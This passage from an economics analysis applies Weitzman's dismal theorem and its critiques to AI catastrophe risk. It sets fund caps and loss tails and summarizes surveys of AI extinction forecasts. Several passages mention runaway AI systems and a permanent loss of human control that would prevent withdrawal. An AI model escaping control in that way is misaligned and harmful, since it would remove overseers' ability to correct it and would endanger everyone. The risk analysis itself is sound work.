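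When η = 2 and the probability *q* is small, the share is *q*λ/(1 + *q*λ). With the same 0.5% risk, society would give up 33% of its consumption if λ were 100 and 98% if λ were 10,000. The expected loss of consumption is about 0.5% in all three cases.

The example has one catastrophe with a known probability, and no fat tail or infinity. The high price comes entirely from λ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly concludes that even a very small risk of extinction from AI can justify giving up a substantial share of consumption.

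### What the floor does to the answer

A floor always keeps the price of a sure future unit finite. The table below continues the example with a standard deviation of 0.46 and adds a case with only three observations.

| Floor *D* | λ | Price if *s* is known | Price with ten observations | Price with three observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 1/100 | about 100 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 19 |
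| 1/1,000 | about 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 430 |
| 1/10,000 | about 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 17,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | about 1 million | 1.5 | 34 | 46 million |

The price gets closer to 1.5, the right answer if the true scale is 0.46, as the number of observations increases along each row. It rises above any figure in either of the last two columns if the floor is lowered far enough. This is called non-uniform convergence, meaning that enough data can bring the price close to 1.5 for any one floor, but no amount of data can do so for every floor at once.

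A modeller can make the expected loss finite with one extra assumption, but the answer may then depend more on that assumption than on anything they have measured. With three observations, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the price by more than twenty, and nobody knows which value is right for a civilization.

The table also shows that the theorem matters little with ten observations. The price hardly changes between λ = 9 and λ = 10,000, so an analyst could choose any floor in that range and get much the same answer. Weitzman accepts that conventional analysis works when *n* + *k* is large relative to λ. He also exempts hazards that threaten only a small part of society's wealth, because the damage cannot exceed that part.

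### Log consumption and dollars

The theorem's fat tail is in log consumption, which is different from the tail that α describes. A designer who confuses the two could misread the theorem in either direction.

The largest possible money loss in Weitzman's model is everything society consumes, so the expected money loss is finite. In the example with ten observations, the chance that consumption falls by more than nine-tenths is 0.027%. If the world consumes $100 trillion a year, these outcomes add at most $27 billion to the expected money loss. But if consumption has no floor, the same outcomes make the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption infinite. The α for recorded losses, whether 1.5 or 0.8, therefore would not determine whether the theorem applies.

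Whether expected welfare loss has a limit depends on the whole chain from the hazard to people's welfare. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) describes a race in the tail between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damage rises. In a formula that many climate models used, 10°C of warming reduced output by only 19%. With damage that mild, even a fat tail of temperatures would hardly affect the result. Likewise, a fat tail in the number of computers that one faulty AI model disables would not by itself make expected welfare loss unlimited. The damage would also have to threaten most of what people live on.

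The events that a catastrophe fund can pay for are far smaller than that. The $130 billion event described earlier would cost 0.13% of $100 trillion. With η = 2, a loss of that size spread over everyone would make an extra dollar worth about 0.26% more, so the welfare loss for society as a whole would be close to the money loss. The welfare loss can be far larger for the victims, whom the fund can pay. Weitzman's model leaves out this difference because it represents everyone as a single person.

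At the other extreme, the fund may have nothing useful to pay with. The theorem concerns the price of a unit of consumption that is certain to arrive, even in the worst future. Millner considers such certainty a very strong assumption for climate policy, and it is at least as strong for a fund. If world consumption fell to one-hundredth of its present level, the fund's $80 billion might buy very little food, because its bonds and shares would be claims on governments and companies that had mostly stopped producing.

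An infinite price for a sure unit of future consumption therefore does not justify an infinite fund target. The cap keeps the expected covered loss finite, and the theorem does not change its size. The theorem concerns outcomes above the cap, including some in which money would no longer help.

### How much is known about AI

Weitzman compares catastrophes using the sum *n* + *k*, which measures how much anyone knows about a hazard. Here *n* stands for evidence from observation, and *k* for prior reasons to think that the scale is limited. He lists about half a dozen catastrophes that might be as bad as climate change at their worst, including pandemics, asteroids, nanotechnology and "runaway computer systems".

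Weitzman discusses only two of the alternatives in detail. He thinks genetically modified crops have a high *k* because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, and one that people chose for their own convenience is unlikely to take over in the wild. Asteroids have a high *n* because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions. Climate change is low on both, since nothing in the geological record resembles such a large and rapid release of greenhouse gases. Weitzman calls the comparison little more than "raw intuition". He gives no numbers for *n* or *k* and does not say where runaway computer systems belong.

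There is a good case for placing AI near the bottom of the scale. No AI catastrophe has happened, and thousands of small incidents are mostly evidence about the middle of the distribution. The model also assumes that every observation comes from the same distribution, but each new generation of AI systems can do things the previous one could not, so evidence about old systems quickly loses value. Weitzman says his conclusion holds much more strongly when the underlying process is changing. As for *k*, AI has no equivalent of the evolutionary argument about crops, because nature has not tested artificial systems that can copy themselves and act on a large scale.

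One reason for a higher position is that developers can experiment on AI models in ways that nobody can experiment on the climate. They can run the same model thousands of times before releasing it and deliberately try to make it fail. They can also correct mistakes faster, since a company can withdraw a faulty model in hours, while greenhouse gases affect the climate for centuries. Many AI harms would also pass through familiar channels, such as software failures, fraud or disease, about which there is already some evidence. An AI system needs chips, electricity and usually human cooperation, and each of these limits some of the ways it could cause harm.

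These arguments are strongest for ordinary failures. Tests can measure how often a model gives bad advice or deletes the wrong files, but they cannot safely reproduce the loss of most of the world's consumption. Quick withdrawal helps only if people notice the problem and still control the system, which would not be the case in a runaway scenario. Past losses through familiar channels may also be a poor guide if AI makes possible attacks or epidemics larger than any on record.

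AI risks therefore fall at different points on the scale. For errors by chatbots and business software, *n* is already substantial and exposure is limited, so the theorem has little relevance. For a runaway system, or for misuse that could kill a large part of humanity, both *n* and *k* look at least as low as they did for climate change in 2009. For climate change, Weitzman could average the upper tails of 22 published studies of how strongly temperatures respond to greenhouse gases, but no comparable set of measurements exists for the scale of an AI catastrophe.

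Weitzman considered climate change the most worrying hazard partly because published science gave a disturbing probability of extreme warming. He put the chance of more than 10°C at about 5% and thought no other catastrophe had such a "smoking gun". By that standard, AI would rank lower because it lacks comparable studies. But his theorem implies that, other things being equal, a tail matters more when we know less about it. A low *n* + *k* means that the estimate of expected welfare loss depends heavily on λ, not that a catastrophe is likely. Someone could therefore think an AI catastrophe much less probable than extreme warming and still have less reason to trust any estimate of its expected welfare loss.

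## Which objections to the dismal theorem succeed

Some critics of the dismal theorem dispute its infinite result, which seems to imply that society should give up almost all its consumption to prevent a catastrophe. Others dispute the broader warning that a cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophe will depend on assumptions about extreme outcomes that nobody can check. Weitzman calls the infinity a "side show" and defends the warning, so an objection can refute the infinite result without refuting most of his argument.

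### A limit on utility

Nordhaus imagines a killer asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. With η above 1, the standard utility formula implies that society should pay even if the chance of a hit is one in 10^1,000,000. Societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

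Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that a limit on utility doesn't remove the problem, because the answer then depends on where the limit is. In a rough example he gave later, Americans value a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If warming of 10°C would end humanity and had a one in 20 chance of happening, each person would pay ten years' income to prevent it. Weitzman admits that this figure has serious flaws. It should be lowered because the event is centuries away and raised because everyone would die, but nobody knows by how much.

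Millner thinks a better utility function can remove the sensitivity too. He uses

*U*(*c*) = ζ(ν + *c*/η)^(1−η)

where *c* is consumption, ζ (zeta) is a scaling constant, and a positive ν (nu) keeps marginal utility finite at zero consumption. In his example η is 4 and log consumption has a very fat tail. The price of a sure future unit changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but it changes little once ν is above 1.

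However, values of ν that high oddly imply that destitution hardly matters. With ν = 1 and η = 4, an extra dollar is worth only 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's consumption. With ν = 0.1 it is worth 150 times as much, and with ν = 0.001 about 4 billion times. The price still depends on ν at any value low enough for destitution to matter much. Published estimates do not settle the value of ν. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, cites some far above 1 and others below zero.

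Millner also argues that choosing between policies is easier than putting a value on each. He cites Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that if utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events cannot change which of two policies is better. But the bound determines how improbable is sufficient. Suppose one policy is worth 1% more consumption than another but adds a small risk of death. Using λ, the value of life from the previous section, that risk reverses the ranking if it exceeds about one in 10,000 when λ = 100, or one in 100,000 when λ = 1,000.

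A limit on utility removes the infinity, but the answer remains sensitive to the limit unless it takes effect early. Conte and Kelly report a study by Stephen Newbold and Adam Daigneault in which society should pay 10% of consumption a year to eliminate warming if consumption cannot fall below 0.5% of its current level, and 99% if the floor is one ten-millionth of that level.

Even a large gap between estimates of willingness to pay may not matter for climate policy. Conte and Kelly point out that, in Nordhaus's model, eliminating carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of world output. Anyone willing to pay more than that would choose the same policy, whether they would pay 10% or 99%.

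### Whether the tail is fat enough

Nordhaus also questions whether economic disasters have fat enough tails. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a small fraction *x* of its normal level is proportional to *x*^α. The reciprocal of consumption then follows a power law with tail index α. Marginal utility at that level is *x*^(−η), so its average is finite only if

η < α

Expected utility is less demanding and is finite if η < α + 1.

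In his 2010 draft, Nordhaus writes the condition for marginal utility as η < *k* + 1, where *k* is the exponent of the probability density of consumption. Since *k* equals α − 1, this is the same as η < α. But when he applies the condition to data, he uses the estimated tail index, α, as *k*. With an index of 3, he concludes that η must be at least 4 for expected marginal utility to be infinite. The correct threshold is 3, and 4 is the threshold for expected utility.

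His main data cover output per head in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He measured declines over ten-year periods and counted any fall of at least 15% as a disaster. Disasters occurred in 11% of the periods, and falls of more than 50% in 1.1%. The last row below uses a separate dataset of consumption in 24 relatively developed countries over about a century.

| Sample | Estimated α | Margin given |
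|---|---|---|
| All disasters, 188 countries | 4.22 | ±0.16 |
| Falls of more than 70%, 188 countries | 2.36 | ±0.75 |
| The 30 largest falls over periods of 5 to 25 years | 2.31 | ±0.43 |
| The 50 largest falls, 24 countries | 3.87 | ±0.55 |

Whether these figures are reassuring depends on η. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) gives a range for η of 1.5 to 4 in macroeconomics and finance. The estimate for all disasters is above that range, but the two estimates for the worst falls are within it. Expected marginal utility would be finite in every row if η were 2, but infinite in two of them if η were 3.

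The margins of error are also too narrow, as Nordhaus warns. His 6,543 ten-year periods overlap, so one long collapse is counted many times. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

A more basic problem is that this test assumes a thinner tail than the theorem does. If the reciprocal of consumption follows a power law, log consumption has an exponential tail. In the theorem, log consumption has a power-law tail, so the measured α keeps falling as losses get deeper. In the previous section's example with ten observations, α would appear to be about 2.5 between a 90% and a 99% loss of consumption, 1.6 over the next tenfold fall and 1.2 over the one after that. Nordhaus's chart ends at a loss of about 90%, so it doesn't cover this range. His estimates of α do fall from 4.2 to 2.4 for the worst cases, as they would under the theorem, but Liberia alone might explain the drop.

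Other critics question the weights that the person in the theorem gives to large scales before seeing any data. Nordhaus objects that scientists also use physics and expert judgement, which the model leaves out. Millner notes that the principle of maximum entropy, a respected rule for representing ignorance, gives weights that fall exponentially as the scale *s* grows. He says the resulting tail is thin, meaning thinner than a power law. But the average is still infinite in the normal case, because the price of a sure future unit grows as e^(η²*s*²/2), faster than any exponential weight can shrink.

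In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) estimated the tail index of the social cost of carbon, the harm from one extra tonne of emissions, in three widely used climate-economy models. Two of the models did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates, which give distant harms more weight. A collection of previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

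The evidence therefore counts against an infinite expected loss over the range of disasters that countries have experienced, at least for moderate risk aversion. It does not cover the much larger losses on which the theorem depends. The published version of Nordhaus's article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), concludes that no universal rule determines when to apply cost-benefit analysis.

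### A limit on the hazard

Expected welfare loss can also be finite because the hazard has a physical limit. For climate change, the main uncertain quantity is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. Nordhaus derived an upper bound from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica, which records carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the simple statistical relationship between the two overstates how much the gas warms the planet. The resulting estimate, about 10.8°C per doubling, is therefore an upper bound. Nordhaus suggests cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at around 12°C.

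In 2010 Christopher Costello and three co-authors calculated the effect of such a ceiling. According to Conte and Kelly, society would pay 3% to 5% of consumption to eliminate all damage from warming, wherever the ceiling lies between 20°C and 50°C. The payment hardly depends on the assumed limit, which seems to answer Weitzman, but this result relies on a mild estimate of damage, in which warming of 11°C costs only 20% of output. With higher damage and greater risk aversion, the payment reaches about 10% when the ceiling is 45°C.

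Millner points out that such damage formulas leave people with something to consume even at average temperatures that would boil their blood. If consumption reaches zero at some temperature below the ceiling, and η is at least 1, any positive chance of that temperature makes expected welfare minus infinity. A limit on the hazard therefore helps only if people could survive at that limit.

Millner grants that the climate takes time to respond. In a simple model, warming *t* years after carbon dioxide doubles is

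*T*(*t*) = *S*[1 − e^(−*K*√*t*/*S*)]

where *S* is climate sensitivity and *K* is a constant. However large *S* is, warming by year *t* cannot exceed *K*√*t*. This gives every date a ceiling, but the ceiling keeps rising and eventually passes any temperature that people could survive.

Estimates of climate sensitivity have narrowed since the debate began. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C and said it could not exclude substantially higher values. Its 2021 assessment gave a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Very high values now look less probable than they did to Weitzman, but we cannot tell from the narrower range how quickly probabilities fall beyond it. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated distributions decline as a power law or exponentially.

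The objection that warming has an upper limit works well against a theorem about temperature, but it is much weaker against one about consumption, because a limit on warming does not by itself limit the damage.

### An infinite price for the first unit only

In the dismal theorem, the infinite price is what society would pay for one small, certain unit of future consumption. Horowitz and Lange (2014) show in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* that even when this price is infinite, society should devote only a finite amount to protection. Larry Karp made a similar argument. The first unit may be infinitely valuable because people in the future might otherwise have nothing. Once society has set aside some units for them, they are certain to have something, so the next unit has a finite value.

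Suppose consumption is 1 today and will be 1 in the future, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it will be zero. With η = 2 and no impatience, the first bit of consumption sent to the future has an infinite price per unit. Yet the best amount to send is only about 0.6% of today's consumption. If the chance of zero is one in 1,000, it is about 6%. Karp also showed that society would never send more than half of today's consumption.

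Millner replies that climate policy cannot send consumption ahead with certainty, since a catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. He assumes instead that spending changes the probability of extreme warming:

- *a* is the share of today's consumption that society spends on reducing emissions.
- *g*(*a*) is the exponent of the temperature distribution. For high temperatures *T*, the probability density falls as *T*^(−*g*(*a*)), so a larger *g* means a thinner tail.
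- γ (gamma) is the steepness of the damage. At high temperatures, consumption falls as *T*^(−γ).
- η is risk aversion, as before, and is above 1.

At high temperatures, the size of the utility loss grows as *T*^(γ(η−1)). Multiplying by the probability density gives *T*^(γ(η−1)−*g*(*a*)), and the total over all temperatures is finite only if this exponent is below −1. Expected welfare therefore converges only when

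*g*(*a*) > 1 + γ(η − 1)

A density exponent is one more than the tail index, so in terms of α the condition is α > γ(η − 1).

Millner takes γ = 2 from Nordhaus's climate model. He models the tail using work by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, in which climate sensitivity equals a constant divided by 1 − *f*, where *f* is the strength of the climate's feedbacks. If *f* follows a normal distribution, the chance of a sensitivity above *T* eventually falls as 1/*T* and the density as 1/*T*². That makes *g* = 2 and α = 1, so even the mean sensitivity is infinite. (Conte and Kelly give this distribution a tail index of 2, which seems to be the density exponent.) The condition becomes 2 > 1 + 2(η − 1), so welfare converges only if η is below 1.5. If γ is 6.7, an estimate Millner takes from Weitzman, the threshold is about 1.15. Many economists use an η above both thresholds.

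What society should do then depends on *g*(*a*). If spending above some level makes the tail thin enough, society should spend at least that much, and its total spending can still be finite. If no amount of spending makes the tail thin enough, expected welfare is minus infinity under every policy. Millner thinks nobody can rule out this second case for climate change.

Horowitz, Lange and Karp are right that an infinite price for the first unit does not mean society should spend everything. But their argument needs a sufficiently safe way to help people in the worst outcomes. If none exists, Millner can restore the theorem's result, but only by using the standard utility formula.

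Another objection is that we can wait for more data and then change course. Conte and Kelly describe models in which a few decades of temperature data thin the tail considerably, leaving time to cut emissions. Weitzman doubts that the warning would come early enough. He cites estimates that about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air remains after 100 years, and about 20% after 1,000 years.

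### A case for action without a fat tail

Pindyck accepts that catastrophes should be central to climate policy but thinks the argument about tails is misplaced. A small but significant probability of a catastrophe can justify expensive prevention if the benefit is large enough, as in Weitzman's example of the 83% sacrifice.

Pindyck shows that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. He compares an exponential distribution of warming with a power law whose tail index is 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% under the exponential and 4.1% under the power law. He assumes that warming of *T* degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + *T*) of its normal level and that η is 2.

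With no limit on marginal utility, its expected value is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the power law. Pindyck then assumes that marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to some level. His formulas give these results:

| Marginal utility stops rising when consumption falls to | Expected marginal utility, exponential | Expected marginal utility, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 of normal | 10.4 | 7.9 |
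| 1/11 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1/16 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 1/100 | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1/1,000 | 13.0 | 298 |

The thin tail gives the higher figure in the first row because it puts more probability on moderate warming. The comparison also depends on expected warming. If the exponential's expected warming is raised from 2°C to 3°C to match the power law's, the thin tail gives the higher figure until the limit is about 1/27 of normal consumption.

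Pindyck is right that knowing whether a tail is fat does not determine how much to spend. However, the lower rows support Weitzman on how much the choice of limit matters. Lowering the limit from 1/16 to 1/1,000 leaves the answer unchanged under the exponential but multiplies it by more than 17 under the power law.

This matters for a policymaker who doesn't know which distribution is right. Weitzman argues that a policymaker who gives each a 50% chance should lean towards the fat tail, because being wrong about it is so much worse. The average of the two figures is 38 with a limit of 1/100, far above the thin-tailed answer, but only about 9 with a limit of 1/6, where leaning towards the fat tail would mean doing less.

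Pindyck adds that society faces other potential catastrophes besides climate change, such as nuclear terrorism and pandemics. If it faced twelve and would pay 10% of output to avoid each one alone, avoiding them all would take 120% of output. It would therefore have to pay less for each. Nordhaus had similarly objected that taking the theorem seriously would dissolve people "in a sea of anxiety" about countless infinitely bad possibilities. Weitzman replies that his list of serious candidates is short, and that the other risks do not make climate change less dangerous. Both replies are fair, but they do not answer Pindyck's budget problem, which arises even with only a few large risks.

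### From one person's utility to society's

Millner sorts the theorem's critics into three groups. Some question its relevance to cost-benefit analysis, some its fat tails and some its utility function. He thinks the first two groups have found faults in Weitzman's model that a different model can repair, and that only the objection to the utility function is robust. The two kinds of repair described above support him, because both use a formula in which utility falls without limit.

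He then complicates his own conclusion by showing that social welfare can be unbounded even when every person's utility has a limit. In his example, a person's utility is −(*v* + *c*)^(−φ), where *c* is consumption, φ (phi) is higher for more cautious people, and *v* is a positive number that keeps utility finite when consumption is zero. Across the population, φ follows a gamma distribution, which has a thin tail.

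With *v* = 0.1 and φ following a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, the average φ is 2. At zero consumption, someone with φ = 2 has a utility of −100, and someone with φ = 10 has a utility of −10 billion. Only about one person in 2,000 has a φ above 10. But whenever everyone's consumption falls below about 27% of today's level, utility worsens with φ faster than the number of people declines, so total welfare is minus infinity.

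This shows that a survey of typical people might miss those whose preferences dominate the total. It is weaker as an argument for infinite social losses. Millner concedes that φ may not extend upwards forever, and any real population has a most cautious member. The result also depends on how the analyst compares one person's utility with another's. If everyone's utility were measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the average could not be infinite.

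Millner also objects that the theorem ignores how many people survive. He prefers a rule that subtracts a fixed critical level from people's average utility and multiplies the result by the number of people. Under this rule, a world with nobody in it has a value of zero, not minus infinity. The critical level is an ethical choice that cannot be derived from data on catastrophes.

### Which objections apply to AI

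The objections based on utility apply whatever causes the catastrophe. If losing all consumption is only finitely bad, an analyst can reject an infinite expected welfare loss from AI without knowing anything about AI. The warning that answers are fragile is harder to reject. In the climate case, the known cost of eliminating emissions made the difference between paying 10% and 99% unimportant. Nobody has a comparable cost estimate for making AI safe, so that difference could still change the decision.

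Pindyck's argument also applies well to AI. A designer can recommend a fund or spending on prevention without proving that AI losses have a fat tail. A credible probability of a large loss is enough, if the measure reduces the harm by more than it costs. His budget problem applies too, since money spent on AI safety can't be spent on pandemics and other risks.

The evidence on economic disasters transfers poorly to AI losses. None of the worst declines in Nordhaus's data came from AI, and they happened to single countries while most of the world could still trade and send aid. A failure in a widely used AI model could harm many countries at once. Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify careful attention to extreme events.

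The ice-core bound has no counterpart for AI losses. It works because the same physical laws governed the climate for 400,000 years while carbon dioxide rose and fell. No similar record exists of AI systems with different levels of ability acting on the world. Losses can't exceed the world's population and everything it owns, but that limit still allows the total loss of consumption, so it doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion.

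Whether an AI policy has a finite value may then depend on which part of the distribution it changes. If a safety rule halved the number of serious incidents but left their relative sizes the same, *g* in Millner's model would not change, so an infinite expected welfare loss would still be infinite. A rule that stopped one failure from spreading, for example by requiring power grids and hospitals to keep working without a shared AI model, could make the tail thinner or remove the worst outcomes.

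## Putting a limit and a probability on AI losses

Expected money loss is finite because people cannot lose more than they have, though expected welfare loss can be infinite in theory. Any finite upper bound on losses rules out an infinite mean, as *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* points out for pandemics. In practice, a fund's designer needs to know how much the expected loss depends on the loss cap *H*.

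### How much the cap matters

In the running example, the mean cost of an event is the area under the exceedance curve. If the analyst counts every loss above *H* as exactly *H*, the curve drops to zero there and the mean, in billions of dollars, is

1 + (*H*^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α), or 1 + ln *H* when α = 1

The table gives the result in billions of dollars per event. A cap of $100 trillion is roughly one year of world output, and $10 quadrillion is the value of about eight billion lives at a little over $1 million each.

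| Loss cap *H* | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | α = 1.0 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2.9 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| $100 trillion | 3.0 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 46 |
| $10 quadrillion | 3.0 | 9.0 | 17.1 | 122 |
| No cap | 3.0 | 11 | infinite | infinite |

When α = 1.5, raising the cap ten-thousandfold adds only about 2% to the mean, so a designer could choose any large cap. The same change more than doubles the mean when α = 1.0 and multiplies it by nearly eight when α = 0.8. However, 1 is not a sharp boundary. In the α = 1.1 column, the mean would exist without a cap, but it still rises by half between the first row and the third.

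Uncertainty about α affects the mean loss more than uncertainty about *H* does. With the cap at $100 trillion, lowering α from 1.5 to 0.8 multiplies the mean by 15, and estimates of α for other hazards cover that whole range.

With a fat enough tail, most of the expected loss comes from events so rare that nobody is likely to observe one. About 62% of the $122 billion in the bottom right of the capped figures comes from the part of losses above $100 trillion. Only one event in 10,000 is that large, or one every 100,000 years on average if there is one event per decade.

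The level of the cap matters more than the method of applying it. Taleb and Cirillo distinguish three methods: discarding losses above *H* and rescaling the remaining probabilities, counting every loss above *H* as exactly *H*, or bending the curve smoothly towards *H*, as their shadow mean does. For α = 0.8 and a cap of $100 trillion, these give mean losses of $36 billion, $46 billion and $42 billion respectively.

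As long as *H* exceeds the fund's cap, the choice of *H* affects only whoever bears the losses above that cap. If the cap is $100 billion per event and α = 0.8, the expected cost to whoever bears those losses is $0.7 billion a year when *H* is $1 trillion, $3.7 billion when it is $100 trillion, and $11.3 billion when it is $10 quadrillion.

### Candidates for the cap

**Insured wealth.** An insurer would naturally set *H* at the most its policies could pay. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, private insurers could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars with some strain, which is far below the first row of the table. The total they have promised is harder to determine, because over 90% of their exposure to AI agents is in policies that do not mention AI. Taleb and Cirillo add that each reinsurance contract has a maximum claim, but one reinsurer can hold many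 contracts on the same risk, so its largest possible loss grows with each contract it sells.

This cap leaves out uninsured harm, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 show how large that harm could be. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the attacks' total cost at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which $42 billion was property and $14 billion was loss of life. Most of the rest was economic activity that people gave up out of fear.

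**World output.** A year of world output is a convenient limit on how much the world could lose in a year, though the $100 trillion figure for it is slightly low. Lloyd's (2024), the London insurance market, published a pandemic scenario whose most extreme version costs $41.7 trillion over five years, or 6.4% of world output in that period. This implies output of about $130 trillion a year. Using $130 trillion as the limit would raise the α = 0.8 mean only from $46 billion to $49 billion.

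A bigger problem is that the damage could last. If a catastrophe permanently reduced a $100 trillion economy by 10%, the loss would be $10 trillion every year. At a discount rate of 2%, those losses would have a present value of $500 trillion, five times the supposed maximum. Output also excludes most of the value of human lives. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that the direct health losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone, about a third of the country's annual output.

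The $10 quadrillion cap values the life of every living person at $1.25 million. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that the US government generally uses $10 million when it sets health and safety rules. Using that figure for everyone would raise *H* to $80 quadrillion and the α = 0.8 mean from $122 billion to $186 billion. A lower figure is defensible because most people are much poorer than Americans, and what people pay for safety depends on their income.

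Both figures have the same weakness as Weitzman's λ, because nobody has observed what people would pay to prevent everyone's death. The resulting cap also isn't based on how much wealth there is to lose. At $10 quadrillion, it equals about a century of world output. Nobody could pay that much in compensation, so the cap should be used for decisions about prevention.

**Future generations.** Extinction would also prevent all later births. Suppose 100 million people would be born each year and the analyst values each life at $1.25 million, or $125 trillion for each year's births. With a discount rate of 2%, all future births are worth about $6 quadrillion, less than the total for people alive now. With a rate of 0.1%, they are worth $125 quadrillion. With no discounting, the total has no limit unless humanity would have died out anyway, and an unlimited total cannot serve as a cap. An analyst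 who includes future people therefore sets *H* by choosing a discount rate, which is an ethical judgement that loss data cannot settle.

### Ordinary accidents and a separate catastrophe

A single power law covers both software failures and human extinction, but it gives extinction an oddly low probability. With α = 0.8, one event in 400,000 would cost $10 quadrillion or more. At one event per decade, the chance of such an event by the end of 2100 is about one in 54,000. Published forecasts of extinction from AI are mostly hundreds or thousands of times higher. For the same curve to give a 5% chance, α would have to be about 0.3, below all the estimates for other hazards. About one event in eight would then cost more than $1 trillion, which is far too many for ordinary accidents.

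The alternative is to model the two separately:

Expected yearly loss = (chance of an ordinary event × its mean cost) + (*p* × *V*)

Here *p* is the yearly probability of extinction or permanent loss of control over AI, and *V* is the value placed on avoiding it. Only the first term still needs α and a cap.

Unless *p* is tiny, the second term dominates. With α = 1.5, ordinary events cost an average of $300 million a year. If *V* is $10 quadrillion, the second term exceeds $300 million a year whenever *p* is above one in 33 million a year. If *p* is one in a million, the second term is $10 billion a year. Refining α would then barely improve the estimate, because the total depends almost entirely on *p* and *V*.

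The main argument for the split is that the two kinds of event have different causes. An ordinary accident ends when someone withdraws the system, which nobody could do after a permanent loss of control. Records of ordinary accidents are therefore poor evidence about a permanent loss of control.

However, the split makes the boundary between the two terms look clearer than it is. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would fit neither term well, and a large accident could weaken governments enough to make a later loss of control more likely. An analyst can add a third term for the middle cases, but it needs its own probability, and adding the terms together isn't enough when one event affects the chance of another.

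The split is useful for a catastrophe fund because extinction would leave nobody to file a claim, so it should not affect the fund target. The fund's payments come from the first term, while the second matters for spending on prevention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that no institution can insure against extinction, but argues that covering related risks may help control them.

### Estimates of the probability

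No statistical method can measure *p*, because the event has never happened. Every published figure is a judgement, and different people may be judging different events. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The table lists these outcomes separately.

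| People asked | Outcome caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
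| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The largest of these samples is the 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered this question. The mean answer was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of the question promotes the idea of an apocalypse. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

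The choice of respondents matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to different wording, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress.

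Selection also affects the 25% figure. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people at a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The survey's report acknowledges that people who work on a risk have usually concluded that it is serious.

The 2022 figures come from a tournament between specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the medians. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the superforecasters earned their record over short periods, so it does not settle which group is right. According to a reader's calculation posted under the summit survey, the middle 90% of the tournament's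 answers on AI extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that after weeks of debate, the two groups still differed by about 20 percentage points.

The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which it questioned in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. If AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives an AI catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 1% chance by 2050. If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, those chances rise to 1% and 5%. These medians don't show how much the experts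 disagree or how uncertain each expert is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement and individual uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation across all the panel's questions.

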